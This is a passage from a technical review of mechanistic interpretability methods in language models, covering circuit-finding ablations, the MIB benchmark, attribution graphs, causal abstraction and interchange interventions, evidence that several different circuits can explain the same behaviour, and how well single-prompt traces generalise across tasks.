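The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of 100%, because the two averages are equal. Dividing first gives scores of 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure on their data. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts even though the average is 87%.

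Some of the differences between procedures arise because they remove different information. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, while patching in its value from another prompt preserves it. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 small would test for the parts that make it predict a name rather than some other word, while replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences would leave that prediction in place and so not test for those parts.

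The choice of ablation is partly a choice about what to explain. When Miller and colleagues matched the expected circuit to the ablation, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly. But this can't justify a score that depends on the order of averaging.

Recent circuits still don't fully match what the network does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits for the "Mary" task that contain 5% of the model's edges. One circuit, found using sentences that name the recipient first, scored −0.12 on those sentences but 0.20 on sentences that name the giver first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 79 heads that keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. A larger circuit of 189 heads does better than the full model. A random set of heads does far worse, so these heads clearly matter, but a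 circuit that beats the model must leave out something the model does, perhaps in parts that work against the right label.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned ideal versions of these requirements into statistical tests:

1. *Equivalence*: the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. In practice, the circuit has to win on roughly 40–60% of prompts.
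2. *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt tells us nothing about the full model's score.
3. *Minimality*: removing any edge matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two compiled programs and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. One of the four was the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

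| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction heads | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict: a circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every prompt never outperforms it, so it fails however small the difference is. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant evidence against the circuit, and they did not check how often these tests miss a real problem. The two trained circuits that did best also came from very small transformers.

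Circuits did better on easier tests. The "Mary" and greater-than circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the "Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model. These circuits therefore include parts that matter a great deal, along with many edges that contribute little.

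In the necessity tests, removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the network. But for the two circuits in GPT-2 small, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement activations came from another prompt, though not when they were zero. The necessity results therefore also depend on the choice of ablation.

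### The MIB benchmark

If every study uses its own procedure, nobody can tell whether new methods are better than old ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to fix this with a benchmark that has standard tasks, models and patching prompts. For each method, they build circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's edges. They then calculate $f$, the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for neuron circuits, in which 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Two scores combine the results for all sizes:

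$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The first score is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the model. The second measures how far a circuit's performance is from the model's, so a circuit with 120% of the model's performance scores as badly as one with 80%. For example, leaving out GPT-2 small's negative name movers should improve the first score and worsen the second.

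On the second score, where 0 is best, random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the "Mary" task in all four ordinary language models. On hard school science questions, the best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. Methods that estimate effects by averaging a slope over several steps, as Marks and colleagues did, generally scored best.

These results are good, but small circuits contribute little to them. A method whose circuits were useless until they contained 1% of the edges could still score about 0.01. The benchmark's choice of ablation is also a convention, so a good score still depends on the patching prompts. If those prompts replace one name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name.

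Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the "Mary" task with a known circuit, so they could check directly whether each method found the right edges. A score of 1 means that a method ranks every true edge above every other edge, and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Patching edges one at a time scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD score on the same task in GPT-2 small. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that the effect of patching one edge may not predict the effect of patching several at once, as with P and Q. A method can find circuits that reproduce one model's output and still be poor at finding the right edges in another.

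A second part of the benchmark tests whether a proposed intermediate step exists. If a model carries the one in 17 + 25, then patching in the "no carry" information from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. Llama's answers matched this prediction at most 65% of the time, even at the best layer. Perhaps the methods failed to find the carry, or perhaps Llama, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, doesn't add by the schoolbook method. Dictionary features did no better in this part than the ordinary coordinates of the activations. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, they scored 70% at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 80% for ordinary coordinates and 88% for directions trained for the purpose.

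*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Two of the more effective strategies for finding circuits were combining several methods and discarding parts whose contributions were unstable. Discarding unstable parts makes sense given how much Miller and colleagues' scores varied from prompt to prompt.

### What the makers of attribution graphs measured

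An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so researchers still need to check how much of the computation the graph covers and whether the original model computes the answer in the same way.

In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer research model about half the time. But the best-known graphs come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which the transcoder's reconstruction error was nearly twice as large (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

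Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. If each node in a chain gets 90% of its input from features and 10% from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the answer entirely through features, so after five steps it is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. In the graph for the research model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Even in the better graph, more than a third of the influence on the answer passed through at least one error node.

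These scores would be just as good if the replacement model reached its answers in the wrong way. To test for this, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical order. This is good evidence that strong paths in a graph tend to be strong in the model. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and the researchers held attention fixed, as the graphs do.

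Some agreement between a graph and the results of an intervention is also guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. With attention fixed, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the edge between them comes from the same weights that carry the change. Whether C and the answer also change is more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

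The least encouraging result comes from making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on one prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate how the original rescales its residual stream. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

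The overall success rate, about a quarter of prompts, is a matter of judgement. Some of the graphs for the other prompts may have been correct but incomplete or too complicated to read. Still, given that rate, we can't infer from the published cases how reliable a graph of an arbitrary prompt would be.

### The Copenhagen loop

A replacement model could match every activation and still get the mechanism wrong, as an example from its makers shows. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contains a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features that is absent from the cross-layer graph.

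Suppose that at each layer, a network adds half its Denmark signal to its Copenhagen signal, and half its Copenhagen signal to its Denmark signal. If the signals start at 1 for Copenhagen and 0 for Denmark, they reach 1.75 and 1.63 after three layers. A single cross-layer feature can reproduce this exactly by detecting Copenhagen at the start, then adding 0, 0.25 and 0.5 to the Copenhagen signal at the three layers, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63 to the Denmark signal. The network and the model built from this feature differ only if someone removes the Denmark signal after the first layer.

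| | Final Copenhagen signal | Final Denmark signal |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, left alone | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Network with the loop, Denmark removed | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Replacement, Denmark removed | 1.75 | 1.13 |

In the network, the Copenhagen signal weakens because it no longer receives input from Denmark. In the replacement, what the single feature adds at every layer is already fixed, so the Copenhagen signal doesn't change. No measure of reconstruction error could reveal this difference.

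Nobody knows whether the original model has the loop, because the single-layer graph also comes from a replacement model. An intervention like the one in the table could help answer the question.

### Testing graphs on greater-than

Another check is to trace a behaviour that researchers have already explained in some other way. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire later trained a cross-layer transcoder, with about 590,000 features and 59% token accuracy, on the same model and used it to trace the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

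Some features looked right, such as the one with the strongest edge to the answer "18", which was active in ordinary text just before later years, including one in Roman numerals. But when the researchers varied the starting year, this feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the input, including "62" after a war that began in 1790. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. A fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, although the task calls for larger ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active on words like the "and" in "pros and cons".

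These features look more like a collection of special cases than the general comparison that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described. The transcoder could be the cause, but so could Goodfire's choice of features from a single prompt, which probably favoured ones specific to 11. The researchers measured each feature's direct contribution to the answer, which ignores how features work together. The earlier circuit is also an imperfect standard, since it is the one that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The replication therefore confirms that graphs find relevant features, but not that they find the right mechanism.

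### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Some areas matched by chance because the researchers had made so many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than expected.

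A standard statistical correction deals with chance correlations. The harder cases are methods that perform well above chance on a trained network but about as well on a random one. This experiment didn't involve circuits, but the paper cites earlier studies in which circuit-finding methods and sparse autoencoders gave plausible explanations of random networks.

A tidy circuit with sensible labels is not evidence on its own that the circuit matches what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, or on one that is only partly trained, and reporting how much stronger the original result is. Using a random network tests whether the method would produce a convincing explanation even without training, whereas Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits tests whether some parts of a trained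 model matter more than others. The main comparisons in *Circuit Tracing* are with graphs made from single-layer transcoders and from neurons, so they don't test whether the method would produce a convincing explanation of an untrained network.

A random network still computes something, and a circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on it may accurately describe that computation. But it would be a mistake to call the circuit a mechanism for judging film reviews. Random networks are therefore a bigger problem for explanations based on labels than for those based on interventions.

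### Graphs as hypotheses

The makers of attribution graphs mainly defend them as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test in the original model. The Dallas experiment is the best example, because Claude itself answered "Sacramento" after the swap. That result would be evidence of an intermediate step even if the graph were wrong about how "Dallas" leads to "Texas". *Circuit Tracing* also argues that necessity is too strict a requirement when several mechanisms work in parallel. In the example with P and Q, P may contribute to the output even though the model can produce the same output without it.

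This defence works for the claims researchers have tested, but not for the rest of the graph. A pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges. Researchers usually intervene on whole groups of features, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use whichever layer gives the largest effect. These experiments can confirm a rough outline, but they are much less likely to reveal a path the graph leaves out, because researchers use the graph to decide what to test.

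*Circuit Tracing* says that researchers should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature, at any layer, affects any other feature. A decisive experiment would use randomly chosen prompts rather than known successes. Researchers would record the graph's predictions for the size and direction of each effect, including effects many layers later, and then intervene in the original model with attention free to change. They would remove some features one at a time and others together, to help reveal backup paths. They would also compare the graph's predictions with those of simpler methods, and repeat the procedure on random networks and on compiled programs whose circuits they already know.

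If the predictions stayed accurate through all the layers and clearly beat the simpler methods, there would be little reason to doubt that the graphs describe how the model works, although a different circuit might predict the same effects. If their accuracy kept falling with distance, as it does in the makers' measurements, the graphs would still help investigators choose experiments, but investigators could not rely on a path they had not tested.

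## Whether a behaviour has one correct circuit

Two different circuits can predict the same effects for every intervention researchers have tried. When that happens, "the circuit for choosing 'Mary'" does not refer to one particular circuit, and an investigator could trace one harmful action to two different lines of a prompt. To tell whether this is a real problem, researchers need a definition of what it means for a network to follow one set of steps rather than another.

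### When an algorithm describes a network

The main definition of when an algorithm describes a network is *causal abstraction*. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables connected by rules. The algorithm describes the network if each variable corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part affects the network's output just as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and proposes it as a common language for interpretability research.

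Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. A researcher guesses that some location $L$ in the network holds $S$, and tests the guess with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
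2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at $L$.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but with the saved activation at $L$.

If $L$ holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the whole sum, the output would be 15. This is ordinary patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output. The hypothesis is right if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds $z$.

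Real networks rarely pass every time, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of input pairs. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ with the activation at $L$ taken from its run on $s$, and $A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ after the corresponding swap at $S$.

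An algorithm can score perfectly at a layer where the network has not yet computed the value the algorithm describes. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested seven algorithms at every layer. The results suggested that the network still held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the complete sum fitted. But an algorithm whose single variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not added anything. This is because replacing everything that matters about (1, 2, 3) with everything that matters about (4, 5, 6) changes the answer to 15 whether or not the network has started adding.

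In the middle layers, only this trivial algorithm fitted fully. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network was in different states for different inputs, and they got better results by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. So even a single layer may have no single correct description.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a large model, nobody can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for four ways in which an explanation could fail to be unique:

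- Several circuits might reproduce the network's behaviour.
- One circuit might have several interpretations, with its neurons standing for different things in each.
- Several algorithms might pass the interchange test.
- One algorithm might pass it at several locations in the network.

They found all four in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. On their own, 85 of the possible circuits gave every right answer, and these had an average of 536 valid interpretations each. The researchers also tested two algorithms by hand, "$A$ or $B$, but not both" and "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$". Both passed the interchange test perfectly, at a total of 159 placements in the network.

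One circuit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two binary inputs, $A$ and $B$, using two neurons that both have the activation $A + B$, which is 0, 1 or 2. Either neuron can be read as computing "or" with a cut-off between 0 and 1, or "and" with a cut-off between 1 and 2. XOR can be computed from "or" and "and", so a researcher could label the first neuron "or" and the second "and", or the reverse, and either account would match the network on all four inputs.

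As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. This offers some hope that language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks, have fewer valid explanations. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

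The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the problem, because to be counted, a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself, as P alone did in the earlier example with a backup path. Tests of necessity would eliminate many such circuits. They wouldn't eliminate the 159 placements as easily, since those had already passed a test based on interventions.

### When the mapping does the computing

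An interchange test depends on which part of an activation the researcher matches to a variable. Early studies matched each variable to a set of neurons. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) first rotates the activations, so that a variable can match a direction spread over many neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, so a researcher could transform the activation with any reversible mapping, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform it back.

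In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under fairly mild assumptions. A fit therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each layer still contains the whole input in some form. Each layer must also be able to produce every possible output, the set of inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

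XOR again shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer only stores $A$ and $B$, and later layers compute their XOR. A researcher chooses a mapping that turns $(A, B)$ into $(A \text{ XOR } B,\ B)$.

| | Stored values | After the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| First run | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second run | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First run, with the first coordinate from the second | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the swap, the later layers receive (0, 0) and output 0, which is the XOR of the second input. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the test gives a perfect score to the claim that this layer has already computed XOR, even though the mapping computed XOR.

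A rotation could not have done this, because no direction in the plane of $A$ and $B$ gives one value for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a different value for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Restricting researchers to rotations therefore prevents the mapping from supplying a non-linear step that the network doesn't compute, but the mapping can still add. If a layer stores $x$ and $y$ as distances along two axes, position along the diagonal between them is already proportional to $x + y$.

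The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the "Mary" task, in which one variable records the order of the names, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. In the largest model, the most flexible mapping scored close to 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Scores for linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

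This is a good practical reason to prefer linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and some networks seem to store information non-linearly, so a linear mapping might miss a real variable. Testing on new material may be a better safeguard. The flexible mapping scored poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the sentences used to fit it.

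### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

The next two studies ask whether language models have the same problem when researchers look for circuits directly. In one, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. Their search chooses edges by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}.$$

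The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it. The last term penalises edges that earlier searches have used. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero, so the circuit has to do the task alone.

For the "Mary" task, the researchers found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two circuits. On eight other tasks, both circuits in each pair scored at least 91%, and they overlapped by 5–11%. When the researchers repeated the "Mary" search 20 times, the circuits contained 7,382 different edges in total, of which only 11 appeared in all 20.

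Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest an essential core, although they conclude that there are many competing mechanisms and no such core. Removing the first circuit cut the model's accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though all but 96 edges of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit were independent, one might expect it to keep the model working. Either it relies heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it. The 11 edges found in every circuit also scored over 90% by themselves, as one would expect of a core.

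The researchers then reduced those 11 edges to three, which still scored 86.7%. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they banned all three, their search failed on the full task but found good circuits for each order of the names separately.

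This tiny circuit may use a crude method. Wang and colleagues had classed the same head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit has none of the edges that determine where the head attends, so the head may lower the score of every name in the sentence, and lower "John" more because it appears twice. That would favour "Mary" without any of the steps in the circuit Wang and colleagues described, so the tiny circuit's success on its own doesn't show that the whole model relies on it.

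The paper also offers a theorem, but it assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output. A counting argument makes such pairs plausible. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If each edge adds between −1 and 1 to the score on one prompt, the total can take only 20,001 values to the nearest thousandth, so some choices must give the same rounded total. But those choices could still share most of their edges.

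### Different circuits that do the same thing

The other study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), changed the words in the prompts but kept the same search method. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.) In its copying task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should answer with the target. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, with a fifth, mixed condition. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

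In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band shared only 39% of their combined edges, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, although the low overlap between bands made the circuits look specialised.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They took the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured the improvement. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the improvement on other bands was 81–97% of the improvement on the edges' own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Many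 of the heads in the common core were the previous-token and induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had described.

An interchange test seemed to support the same conclusion. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the output followed the swapped activation as often as it did within a band. This is weaker evidence than the transfer results because they swapped the whole residual stream at the last position, at whichever layer worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the test could succeed however the model had found it, as with the trivial algorithm for adding three numbers.

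The most convincing part of the study is a check that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

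### Whether the two results conflict

Both papers conclude that researchers shouldn't treat one extracted circuit as *the* mechanism. They disagree about what the variety of circuits means, and neither group ran the test that would settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues compare circuits mainly by their edges and accuracy, which doesn't show whether two circuits with few common edges carry the same information. For example, both circuits might send later heads the position where "John" first appeared, but through different parts of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues never penalised overlap between circuits, so they can't rule out another circuit for copying that avoids the common core they found. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether the model has several independent routes or one redundant route from which the search picks different edges.

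The tasks may also differ. Copying a repeated sequence has a well-understood mechanism, and there was little reason to expect that mechanism to change with word frequency. The "Mary" task has two name orders, and the model may handle them differently. So generalising from either task to behaviours such as deception would be premature.

### What to do about several good explanations

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This response works only if people say what they need to predict. For the toy networks that output $2B$ and $2A$, either description is good enough unless someone wants to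 delete $B$.

A second response is to require more of an explanation than being the smallest circuit, since a difference of one node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever the explanation leaves out, and combining several kinds of test. The results with new names are a reason to add a test on unfamiliar inputs. Under stricter criteria, however, there may be no circuit that passes every test, since the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small already fail some of the existing ones.

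The third is to treat equivalent circuits as one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out edges found by chance, but it can exclude a real alternative. If a model can use P or Q, and three searches return P, P and Q, a majority vote keeps P and discards Q. It would be better to look for what the circuits have in common at a higher level, such as passing on the position of the repeated name. Circuits that give the same answers would then count as equivalent only if they also respond the same way when researchers change that information.

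### Feature dictionaries

Using features as nodes could remove the ambiguity caused by heads and neurons that have several functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call it an open question whether feature circuits are equally non-unique.

Attribution graphs have a clear advantage here because researchers calculate the edges instead of searching for them. Once they have fixed the transcoder, the prompt and the attention pattern, there is only one unpruned graph. They also train the transcoder before they have a hypothesis about the prompt, so it is less likely to introduce the computation they are looking for.

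But this moves much of the uncertainty into the choice of dictionary. The Copenhagen loop, for example, appeared with one kind of transcoder and not with the other. Even dictionaries of the same kind can differ between training runs. Pruning and labelling add further choices, much as the two neurons with activation $A + B$ could each be "or" or "and". So a feature circuit may be unique for a given dictionary without being the only good explanation of the network.

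### Experiments that would help

Researchers could apply the method from each 2026 study to the other's task. On the copying task, they could run the search that penalises overlap and see whether it finds a circuit without the usual induction heads. On the "Mary" task, they could take two circuits with little overlap and change the information each one carries about the position of the repeated name. If the change has the same effect in both, and the places that carry this information also matter in the full model, the two circuits are probably partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

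Prompts on which the circuits disagree would be even more informative. For example, on sentences that repeat both names, a circuit that only makes repeated names less likely should make different errors from one that tracks positions. Researchers could search for many such prompts and check which circuit's errors match the full model's. They could test graphs from several independently trained dictionaries in the same way, using interventions as well as new prompts. Some circuits might still agree with the model and with each other on everything researchers can measure. Choosing between those circuits would not change any prediction, so there would be little reason to insist that only one is correct.

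## Whether single-prompt traces add up to general circuits

The circuit behind one answer might not apply to the next prompt, even if researchers agreed on it. The trace of 36 + 59 includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is irrelevant to 41 + 23. A claim about how Claude does addition has to cover both sums. Researchers have tried to develop general claims by tracing many prompts to see what recurs, and by reading connections from the weights, which are the same on every prompt.

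### A thousand prompts per task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing "Mary", multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard school science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

On each prompt, they estimated how much every node affected the right answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these. They then measured *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

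$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits ABCD, ABCE and ABFG, where each letter is a node. Nodes A, B and C appear in at least two of the three circuits, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the prompts' circuits, and reuse is the average of these fractions, 67%.

A circuit that recurs on every addition prompt could still be one the model needs for every task, so Li and Subramani also measured a *specificity gap*. If ablating addition's circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points.

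They did this with two kinds of node and two methods for estimating effects. One method, EAP-IG, averages a slope over several points, much as Marks and colleagues did. The other, RelP, is the method Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits.

| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
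| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit damages a second task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Ablating the few that do recur usually does much more damage than ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

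The Gemma models show high reuse and low specificity because each circuit includes most of the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 nodes, and with EAP-IG nearly all of those are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. The circuits for addition and logic would therefore be almost the same even if the blocks did completely different things for each task.

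The other models have more heads, so their circuits could differ more, but they still shared a core. In one Llama model, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six task circuits. One of the heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani compared it with each of the other tasks and ablated only the nodes exclusive to addition's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

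### Two methods, two circuits

Switching between the two methods for estimating effects changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. For the same task in the same model, the two methods shared only 23% of the nodes that either chose, or 16% for neurons. The circuits that EAP-IG gave for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

The trade-off between reuse and specificity appears with both methods, and when the researchers replace activations with averages instead of zeros, so it probably isn't an artefact of one procedure. Claims about particular nodes are less secure. Ablating head-and-block circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random nodes did, but the difference averaged 56% of the original accuracy for circuits found with EAP-IG and only 11% for those found with RelP.

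### The same role, different features

Li and Subramani tested dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B, using a public set of sparse autoencoders. Average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for heads and blocks. The specificity gap was about the same as for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits (226 nodes against 2,242), which makes them easier to read but not more general. Dictionaries four times as large didn't increase reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

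The "Mary" task shows a limitation of the measure. At least half of the prompts had 256 features in common, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own circuit instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

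One would expect low reuse if the model had a general method but separate features for separate names. A rule such as "give the name that appears only once" has a slot that a "Mary" feature fills on one prompt and a "Kelly" feature fills on another. Reuse counts a node only when the same node appears again, so it can't detect the slot. Low reuse is therefore weak evidence against a general mechanism, although it is good evidence that nobody can describe the mechanism by listing the features that recur.

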